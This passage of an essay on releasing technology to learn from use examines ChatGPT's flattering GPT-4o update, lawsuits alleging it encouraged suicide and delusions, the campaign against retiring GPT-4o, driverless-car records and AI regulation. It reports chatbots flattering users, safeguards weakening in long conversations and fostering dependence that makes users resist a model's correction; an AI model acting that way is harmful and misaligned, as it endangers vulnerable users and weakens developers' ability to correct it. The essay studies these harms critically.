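So the model very probably improved, though outsiders can't determine by how much. The improvement is in what ChatGPT tells people, and OpenAI didn't measure whether fewer of them hurt themselves.

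OpenAI published newer figures in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). It had developed "safety summaries", short temporary notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations, which let the model recognise a danger that no single conversation reveals. In internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe replies rose by 50 per cent. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, it rose by 39 per cent with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, with the model still failing four times in ten, or a rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

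### The Raine case

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put keeping him engaged ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race.

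OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the court that November, it argued that his full chat history showed this, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* reports (Kang, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the family's complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. Edelson called the answer disturbing. Metz quotes him objecting that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

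Adam's father counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, and OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. Both counts could be right. If so, ChatGPT referred Adam to help roughly once for every dozen times it mentioned suicide. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour because they are evidence that it had trained the model to refer people to help. They also mean that the model had responded to signs of danger over 100 times, and that repeating the advice wasn't working.

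OpenAI's point about Adam's history is stronger. He might have died even without ChatGPT, and nobody can tell from the public documents. But a history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause, and a careful assessment would have started with people who have that history.

The argument about misuse may succeed in court, but it is a poor excuse for not anticipating the danger, because anyone can foresee that a suicidal teenager will talk about suicide to a chatbot even if its terms forbid it.

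Whatever the court decides, the most useful evidence of what OpenAI had learned is its own acknowledgment, on the day the family sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. OpenAI said it had learned this over time but didn't say when. Either it knew before April 2025 and left vulnerable people exposed to a known fault, or it had kept GPT-4o on sale for almost a year without discovering how the model behaved in the conversations that lonely users were most likely to have.

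OpenAI could have identified the problem at least roughly before release by simulating long conversations with users in crisis, as it has since begun to do. By October 2025 it had a test set of difficult long conversations based on real cases, and it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on them. In February 2026 it announced new methods for simulating extended conversations about mental health. Real conversations must have made these tests more realistic, which is a fair argument for early release. But even a crude simulation would have shown that the safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

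### Later suits and rulings

Other families and users also sued OpenAI after the Raines did. The Superior Court of California's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought the Raine case and others together before one court in San Francisco. The group initially had twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health.

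The rulings so far mostly concern procedure. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the suit or wait for a similar state case. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Seeborg found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve everything, and Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. The same day a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May. His former girlfriend alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither order decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

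State governments have also sued. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, accuses OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings and cites two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support, KAFE reports. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI gave a different answer to a woman suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

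On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants limits on the testing of advanced AI.

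When several states began investigating the safety of ChatGPT's users in June, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had protections in place. The October charge would matter even if releasing ChatGPT had been low-stakes, because parents who have heard that a product is safe can't weigh its risks for their children, however small.

One of the private suits filed that week concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him over three months into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. OpenAI's answer to the Raines relies on Adam's earlier difficulties, so if the lawyers' account of Mathias is accurate, the company will need a different one. His father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI will help cure cancer and make people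 more productive, but points out that "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old".

That is a good reply to people who weigh AI's general benefits against the harm to children. It works less well against the benefits children themselves get from ChatGPT, such as help with homework. But a developer could keep most of those benefits and still have its chatbot refuse to spend three months discussing the meaninglessness of life with a 15-year-old.

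Lawsuits are poor evidence of how common a harm is. Lawyers choose the worst cases. Some grieving families may blame a chatbot that made no difference, while others never find the conversations. The suits can establish that the harm happens, and how, if the plaintiffs prove their allegations.

### The users who defended GPT-4o

OpenAI could undo the April update overnight because hardly anyone had grown attached to a version that was a few days old. The underlying model, GPT-4o, was much harder to remove. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but paying customers protested so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o came back for paying users and stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

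The protesters had different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of emotional attachment in 27 per cent of them. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Others had built their work around the model and complained that losing it without notice hurt their business. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, a Japanese user says the old model was like a friend and reports crying all morning. The campaign also became organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,000 posts and found that about one in nine concerned collective action.

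OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*). If a few hundred million people use ChatGPT each day, that is a few hundred thousand people. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share may understate how many wanted it. Some users didn't accept the decision and began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI also kept the model available to outside developers.

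This is Collingridge's control dilemma on a small scale. GPT-4o had been in use for about 15 months when OpenAI first tried to remove it, and removing it took another six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. Training on users' approval makes such opposition more likely, because it produces models that people want to keep.

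The protests slowed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, though they didn't prevent it. A developer can't promise to correct a system quickly if its users will fight the correction. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", and the people most attached to it may have been among those most at risk from its faults. But the protests don't prove that GPT-4o harmed the protesters. Those who found it comforting may have been right, and people are worse off when they lose a useful tool.

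### What the lessons cost

Five days was the exception among OpenAI's correction times.

| Fault | Earliest date on record | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | 24 April 2025, when the rollout began | Earlier version restored by 29 April | 5 days |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | 11 April 2025, if the Raines' account is right | Improved model in early October, which reduced the fault | At least 25 weeks |
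| Warning signs missed across separate conversations | 26 August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged the problem | Safety summaries, announced 14 May 2026 | At least 37 weeks |

Users of all kinds noticed the flattery and complained about it. Long conversations about suicide involved far fewer people, who were talking in private and were often in no state to report a fault. Use therefore exposed the flattery, the less dangerous fault, much faster. In the 25 weeks before the October model, ChatGPT's users accumulated more than 12 billion user-weeks. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent held throughout, about 19 million of those user-weeks included signs of suicidal planning. Most of those conversations may have gone well, but 25 weeks is far too long to call the harm quickly correctable.

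OpenAI did learn things that could make later systems safer. It learned that rewarding approval can train a model to please people at their own expense, which would be more dangerous in a model clever enough to hide what it was doing. OpenAI may also explore whether methods it learned from conversations about suicide, such as safety summaries, could help prevent biological and cyber catastrophes, where someone might spread a dangerous request over many innocent-looking conversations.

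But the lessons haven't carried over reliably even from one version of ChatGPT to the next. In October 2025, OpenAI reported an 80 per cent fall in poor replies about emotional reliance and said it would add the subject to its standard safety tests for future models. Yet Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, released the following spring, encouraged unhealthy reliance far more often than the model before it. The two measures differ, so GPT-5.4 may still have been better than the models of summer 2025, but it was a large step backwards on a problem OpenAI already knew about.

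Society also adapted, as Altman had argued it would. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents, doctors, courts and state governments now pay much more attention to what chatbots tell vulnerable people. That would have been unlikely if nobody had used chatbots. But the controls came a month after the Raines sued, and much of the public learned of the danger from bereaved parents.

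OpenAI has had to pay lawyers and may have to pay damages, but ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026. If the plaintiffs are right, the people harmed most were users in crisis, children whose parents thought they were getting homework help, and people like Suzanne Adams, who died because of what a chatbot had told someone else.

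## On what conditions may people be exposed while developers learn?

Some philosophers of technology think that people who used ChatGPT in 2025 were taking part in an experiment, though few users thought so. These philosophers also think that anyone who learns from the public this way owes it much of what a medical researcher owes a volunteer. The rules for medical research are a natural place to start, even though a chatbot is not a drug, because doctors have spent decades working out how to expose people to something nobody fully understands yet.

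### Technology as a social experiment

In 1983 the textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, described engineering as social experimentation. Van de Poel develops this idea, arguing that however carefully engineers test a new technology, some of its effects on society appear only once people live with it, so introducing it is an experiment even if nobody calls it one. Society can't avoid such experiments, but it can insist that someone limits them, monitors them and is able to stop them.

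To find out what a responsible experiment would involve, he went through three codes of research ethics article by article: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors; the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration; and the US government's Common Rule. Nearly every obligation in them fell under one of four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. He then rewrote the obligations as 16 conditions for technology, where the risks may be unknown and it is harder to say who the subjects are.

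Seven of the conditions concern harm. People who introduce a technology must first use every other reasonable way of learning about its risks, such as laboratory tests. They must monitor the risks while protecting privacy, be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. They must also scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society doesn't come to depend on one technology, and avoid weakening society's ability to cope with surprises. The last three conditions come from Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky, who defended trial and error.

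For the principle of doing good, van de Poel requires a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. Respect for autonomy requires that subjects know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approves it. Justice requires that hazards and benefits be distributed fairly and that vulnerable people be excluded, be given extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology. It also requires that harm be reversible or, if it is not, that victims be compensated.

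Van de Poel's conditions are weaker than the medical rules in two ways. The Nuremberg Code prohibits experiments that researchers have reason to think will cause death or disabling injury. Van de Poel requires only that harm be reasonably contained, because nobody can rule out harm from a technology with unknown effects. He also drops the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, since people seldom know enough about a new technology to compare them. Both changes make sense for unknown harms, but a developer could abuse them to excuse known ones. If a company has good reason to expect that some of its users will die, the Nuremberg Code's stricter rule should apply.

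Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience with it.

### Why consent is not enough

Martin and Schinzinger thought informed consent could justify these experiments, but van de Poel finds that unworkable for most technology. A new technology may affect so many people that nobody could identify and ask them all. If everyone had to agree, a single person could veto a technology that would benefit millions. People also need information about the risks to give informed consent, and that information may not exist yet.

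Martin and Schinzinger tried to avoid the difficulty by letting a representative group consent for everyone in a similar position. Van de Poel replies that each member still has a veto if the group must be unanimous, and he doubts that approval by a majority still counts as informed consent. He would accept approval by a democratic body but not call it consent. The subjects' rights to influence the experiment and leave it, together with the conditions on justice, are meant to stop the majority from sacrificing a few people for everyone else.

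His objections to consent are strongest for collective risks such as a nuclear meltdown, where one person can't opt out while the neighbours accept the risk. He notes that the risks of some products, such as sunscreen containing nanoparticles, fall mainly on the people who use them. Most of the risks a chatbot poses to its own users are of this kind. Someone who objects can decline to use it without stopping anyone else, and a company that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations can tell users so. His objections therefore don't excuse a chatbot's developer from asking users for consent.

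Millar and Heppner (2023) explain in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* that asking for consent would require the developer to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out. Ordinary licence agreements don't do this. In a study published in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether cheerful or gloomy posts would change the mood of what they wrote. The researchers argued that the users had agreed to this by accepting Facebook's data policy.

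Even proper consent would protect only some of the people at risk from a chatbot. A 15-year-old can't consent on his own, and someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh a warning. A user also can't consent on behalf of a stranger whom the chatbot helps him stalk.

### Is a product launch research?

University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval to experiment on people, but AI companies usually don't. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She partly blames the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which a product is never finished and the company studies its users in real time. She adds that regulation often makes individuals responsible for using AI safely, even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

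In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing that "gradual iterative deployment" is the best way to deal with its drug's known safety problems. Nobody would take that seriously, he writes, and he wants AI companies to test their products on informed volunteers first. He is right that releasing a product repeatedly doesn't by itself make it safer, but he goes too far when he calls the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure", since OpenAI does monitor its models and withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

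Millar and Heppner compare AI with vaccines. Even at the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to test a vaccine's safety by giving it to everyone. The comparison is powerful because people died waiting for the vaccines, which rarely happens with a chatbot. But it doesn't show that developers must find every harm before release. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial, so by the rule of three, a harm that nobody in the trial suffered could still have affected up to about 1 in 7,000. Regulators relied on monitoring after release to find rarer harms. A company can also improve a chatbot after release, unlike a vaccine that has already been injected, but this helps only with harms that a later correction can repair.

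The usual reply is that selling a product is not research. Every business learns from its customers, and it would be absurd to make a restaurant ask an ethics committee before changing its menu to see what sells. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, whereas most companies only want a better product. Consumer law already covers products that hurt people.

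Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, asks whether anything justifies holding companies' experiments to a lower standard than universities'. He finds that company research can be just as dangerous, takes place in the same streets and homes, and often has the same aims. He admits that his argument is inconclusive on whether corporate researchers have different professional duties. He also shows how unequal rules let people avoid review. Academics at Cornell University worked on the Facebook study, but Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen doesn't accuse the academics of planning this, but others could avoid review this way on purpose.

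He acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that companies and universities could also be put under the same rules by relaxing the rules for universities. He also says there is little evidence on whether ethics rules make research safer. An ethics committee at an AI company might produce a lot of paperwork without protecting anyone, especially if it can't delay a launch.

Still, AI companies are less able than the restaurant to claim that they are only selling a product. Altman argued at TED that developers learn to make systems safe by putting them into the world. If companies expose people in order to learn, those people are research subjects in every sense that matters morally. A company that is just selling a product can't count the lessons in favour of the release, and has to show that the product is safe enough for the people who buy it.

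### Driverless cars before 2024

Companies have tested driverless cars on public roads for years, among people who never agreed to it. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to Millar and Heppner, this was the first time a car driving itself had killed a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking system while it tested its own software, which it said would reduce erratic behaviour. The software detected Herzberg but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver didn't brake in time. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

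A medical researcher normally may not withhold an effective treatment from patients to test a new one. Millar and Heppner would apply the same principle, called the standard of care, to cars, which would have meant leaving Volvo's automatic braking system enabled. They cite a safety researcher who thought the system might have saved Herzberg.

This principle is especially useful for protecting people who cannot be asked for consent, because it forbids experiments that take away protection they already have. It also applies to chatbots. Search engines have long shown a helpline number above the results when someone searches for ways to commit suicide. A chatbot that replaces a search engine should offer at least this much protection, even after several hundred messages.

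The crash that ended Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, shows a different failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Less than two months earlier, California had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service in the city over the objections of city officials. Three weeks after the crash, the state suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024.

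Pulling over was a terrible response to this collision, though it is sensible after most, so the fault was the kind of surprise that defenders of learning from use have in mind. But a regulator can't decide whether to widen access if the company hides what went wrong, and a company that may lose its permit has a strong reason to hide it. Millar and Heppner therefore want AI developers to report harmful events much as drug companies must, and suggest that an industry could agree in advance on how much harm should halt a test.

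### How safe must a car be before it learns on the road?

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the sale of driverless cars once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing sales earlier saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, it saved more lives in every combination of conditions they tried.

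RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, do 80 per cent of American driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040, take 30 years to reach the same share of driving, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

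The early start matters because it brings forward the years in which driverless cars save the most lives. If 40,000 Americans a year would die on the roads without driverless cars, then cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers and do 5 per cent of the driving would save 200 lives a year. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and do 80 per cent of the driving would save 28,800. Bringing the whole transition forward by one year would therefore save about 28,800 more lives in the long run. Even if the first cars were 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, using them for 5 per cent of driving over five years would cause about 1,000 additional deaths. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents this as a trade between smaller risks now and larger gains later. It is an especially clear example of the stake-based argument, because the lessons and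 the benefits are both measured in lives saved on the road.

But much of the gain in the two scenarios comes from people starting to switch 20 years sooner, not from learning. Early sales make cars nearly perfect five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040. A developer that could learn nearly as fast from simulations and a test fleet with trained drivers would have much less reason to sell a car that drives barely better than a person.

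A regulator would also struggle to enforce the 10 per cent rule. RAND admits that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. At that rate, a car that really was 10 per cent safer would have to drive roughly 200 million miles to give testers an 80 per cent chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that it was better than human drivers. A car that was 80 per cent safer would need only about two million. More people die under the stricter policy in RAND's model, but a regulator could check compliance with it using a small fleet.

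Kalra thought the right bar was probably "somewhere in between", rather than the lowest one, and warned that a backlash against one crash might stop the whole industry. Cruise's collapse partly supports her warning, though Waymo carried on. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the work.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to draw any conclusions about deaths. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about three instead of 58.

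Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can check them. The largest assumption in the comparisons is that the police never hear of 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), covered about 50 million miles up to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind drivers must report to the police, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars drive only on city streets Waymo has already mapped.

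Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to share the road with these cars. But Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. People who didn't consent to the experiment are much safer because of it, which is a far better justification to offer them than the benefit to society as a whole. Uber couldn't have offered it to Herzberg's family, and neither could Waymo have offered it when it started, because nobody had the figures. The protections in place at the time, such as trained safety drivers, low speeds and small fleets, can justify the early stages instead.

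Waymo's results are good evidence for widening access gradually, but weaker evidence for RAND's low threshold of 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because the cars in these figures are far safer than that.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo's figures exclude freeways because its benchmarks cover only crashes on ordinary streets. By November 2026, it was offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a different freeway.

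California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, and it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

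The state had reason to act even though nobody had been hurt in the incidents. The people most at risk from a car in a construction zone are road workers, who rely on the closure for protection. Waiting for one of them to die would have revealed nothing that the near misses hadn't already shown, and Waymo had tried to correct the fault and failed. A defender of Waymo could still call the ban an overreaction, since human drivers hurt people on freeways every day. The ban will lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are as much safer on freeways as they are in cities, but we can't tell from the published comparison whether they are.

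The ban is a good example of staged release working as it should. An outside body moved the company back one stage within a week of the Route 101 incident, but let it continue in the cities where its record is good. No regulator had similar power over ChatGPT in 2025.

### From drug trials to an AI that prescribes

New drugs are tested in stages before anyone may sell them. In the United States, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 100 volunteers in phase 1 to find a safe dose. They then test whether it works and what side effects it has, in up to several hundred patients in phase 2 and about 300 to 3,000 in phase 3. If the regulator approves the drug, researchers continue to study it in phase 4, after it goes on sale.

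Drug companies also learn by exposing people and release products with unknown rare harms. Their practice differs from OpenAI's in that the early subjects are informed volunteers, the number of subjects grows slowly, and someone outside the company decides whether the drug may be sold.

Utah is trying something similar with AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that on 5 October the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the doctor reviews the system's decisions after it makes them, and from then on reviews only a weekly sample.

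These numbers are too small to reveal rare mistakes reliably. If the system made a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of an error among the first 100 patients and about a 39 per cent chance among the first 500. If it later wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and the doctor checked 50 of them, the doctor would find such an error about once every 20 weeks. By then, about 20 patients would have had a wrong prescription.

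That rate would be alarming for heart drugs, but it may be acceptable here because Utah has limited the harm an error can do. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, because isotretinoin is a pill. Most mistakes will result in a rash or spots that don't clear up. The pilot would be much harder to defend if Utah lengthened the list but kept the same schedule. Moving to the next stage should also depend on how often the doctor had to overrule the system. If reaching the hundredth patient is enough, the schedule doesn't test whether the system is safe.

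Utah's schedule reduces supervision as experience grows. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, suggest also matching the precautions to how much the system does alone. The group, which includes van de Poel, turns his conditions into procedures for AI in schools, using a scale of six levels from full control by the teacher to full automation. They recommend gradual testing at the lower levels and would require it from the fourth, where the teacher sometimes hands over supervision to the system. From that level on, researchers would also have to ask about problems instead of waiting for someone to report them. A teenager who confides in a chatbot at night has no teacher or doctor watching, so on this reasoning the chatbot's developer should ask such users how they are.

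### Three releases against the conditions

The table shows how Waymo's taxis, the Utah pilot and a worldwide chatbot launch (for example, ChatGPT up to mid-2025) score on van de Poel's conditions. The scores are judgements, and some of the Utah scores depend on how the state runs the pilot.

| Condition | Waymo's taxis | Utah's acne pilot | Worldwide chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding harm** | | | |
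| Other ways of learning come first | Mostly | Unclear | No |
| Somebody monitors the risks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Somebody can and will stop it | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| Reasonable containment of risks | Yes in cities, not on freeways | Yes | Partly |
| Deliberate scaling up | Yes | Yes | No |
| No lock-in | So far | Yes | No |
| Society stays resilient | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
| **Doing good** | | | |
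| Reasonable hope of benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear responsibilities | Mostly | Mostly | Disputed in court |
| **Autonomy** | | | |
| Subjects know about it | Passengers do | Probably | Poorly |
| Democratic approval | Yes in California | Yes | No |
| Subjects can influence it | A little | A little | Mainly by rating replies |
| Subjects can withdraw | Passengers can | Yes | Users can |
| **Justice** | | | |
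| Protection for the vulnerable | Yes | Partly | Too little |
| Fair share of risks and benefits | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | Partly | Mostly | Disputed in court |

Adding up scores across the conditions would be a mistake. A chatbot that met every condition except the one about vulnerable people could still kill children, and no amount of good monitoring would make up for those deaths.

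OpenAI would object that the table is unfair to a general-purpose product, because nobody can ask a democratic body to approve every new version of a chatbot, and because the benefits to hundreds of millions of people matter too. The objection about approval is partly right, since a legislature would judge software updates poorly. But it could instead approve the rules under which a company may update its product, as California does with driverless taxis.

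The chatbot's other low scores have less to do with its being general-purpose. Besides simulating long conversations about suicide, OpenAI could have capped the number of users, started with adults, or told parents that a chatbot used for homework would also discuss suicide with their children. These measures would have slowed the chatbot's growth.

Letting users influence the experiment can also backfire, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on their thumbs-up ratings. The influence Van de Poel has in mind is more like a say in what the company tests and when it stops. Users may make bad choices there too, as some perhaps did when they campaigned to keep GPT-4o, so their influence can't replace protection for the people most at risk.

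### What staged release cannot reveal

Several of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought that deploying powerful models in stages would help developers notice risks early and adapt their safeguards. Others had doubts, most importantly that some harms appear only at a larger scale or among more varied users.

A driverless taxi that stops at a broken traffic light blocks one lane. In a power cut, a thousand taxis with the same software may all stop at once and block traffic across a city, including ambulances. A trial with 20 taxis would never show this, although engineers could simulate it.

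The variety of participants matters even in a small pilot. If 25 of Utah's first 500 acne patients had dark skin, and the system made no serious mistakes with them, its rate of serious mistakes for such patients could still be as high as 12 per cent by the rule of three. The overall limit of 0.6 per cent would not show this. Before moving to the next stage, a developer should decide how many people it needs from each group, not just how many altogether.

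Some experts pointed out that people who want to misuse a model can wait for the full release. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months in which it released GPT-2 in stages, but anyone with a serious plan had a reason to wait for the best version. A pilot with no reported incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents than about attacks. If it misses a major risk, it may do harm by making everyone more confident. One expert also worried that restricting early access would create inequality, which matters when the product is valuable but hardly justifies exposing everybody to an unknown danger at once.

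Several experts said that staged deployment wouldn't apply to open-source models. A developer can still run a model on its own computers for a limited group first, and the survey's description of staged deployment requires this before a company publishes the model. But publication is the last stage, and afterwards the developer can no longer meet van de Poel's conditions on monitoring and stopping. It therefore has to judge the model before publication by what people could do with it after removing the safeguards.

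## What does the law require before release?

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States requires developers to get a licence before releasing a chatbot, but both have laws that require some developers to assess some harms first. The EU's rules apply depending on what a system is for or how many people use its platform. The new American state laws on powerful models apply depending on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A chatbot that talks with a suicidal teenager for months can fall outside nearly all of these rules, leaving his family to sue after harm has occurred.

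### How the EU sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts systems mainly by intended use. It bans a few, including systems that exploit someone's age or disability in a way likely to cause significant harm. It imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other systems alone.

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by the European Commission, gives two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must already check before sale, as with many medical devices. The second is to have a use listed in an annex, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or helping the police.

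Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must identify the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, including those from predictable misuse. It must reduce those risks, test the system against thresholds it has set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. These requirements are close to the precautionary approach, and they apply however few people might be harmed. But for most of the listed uses, the company that wants to sell the system also decides whether it is safe enough.

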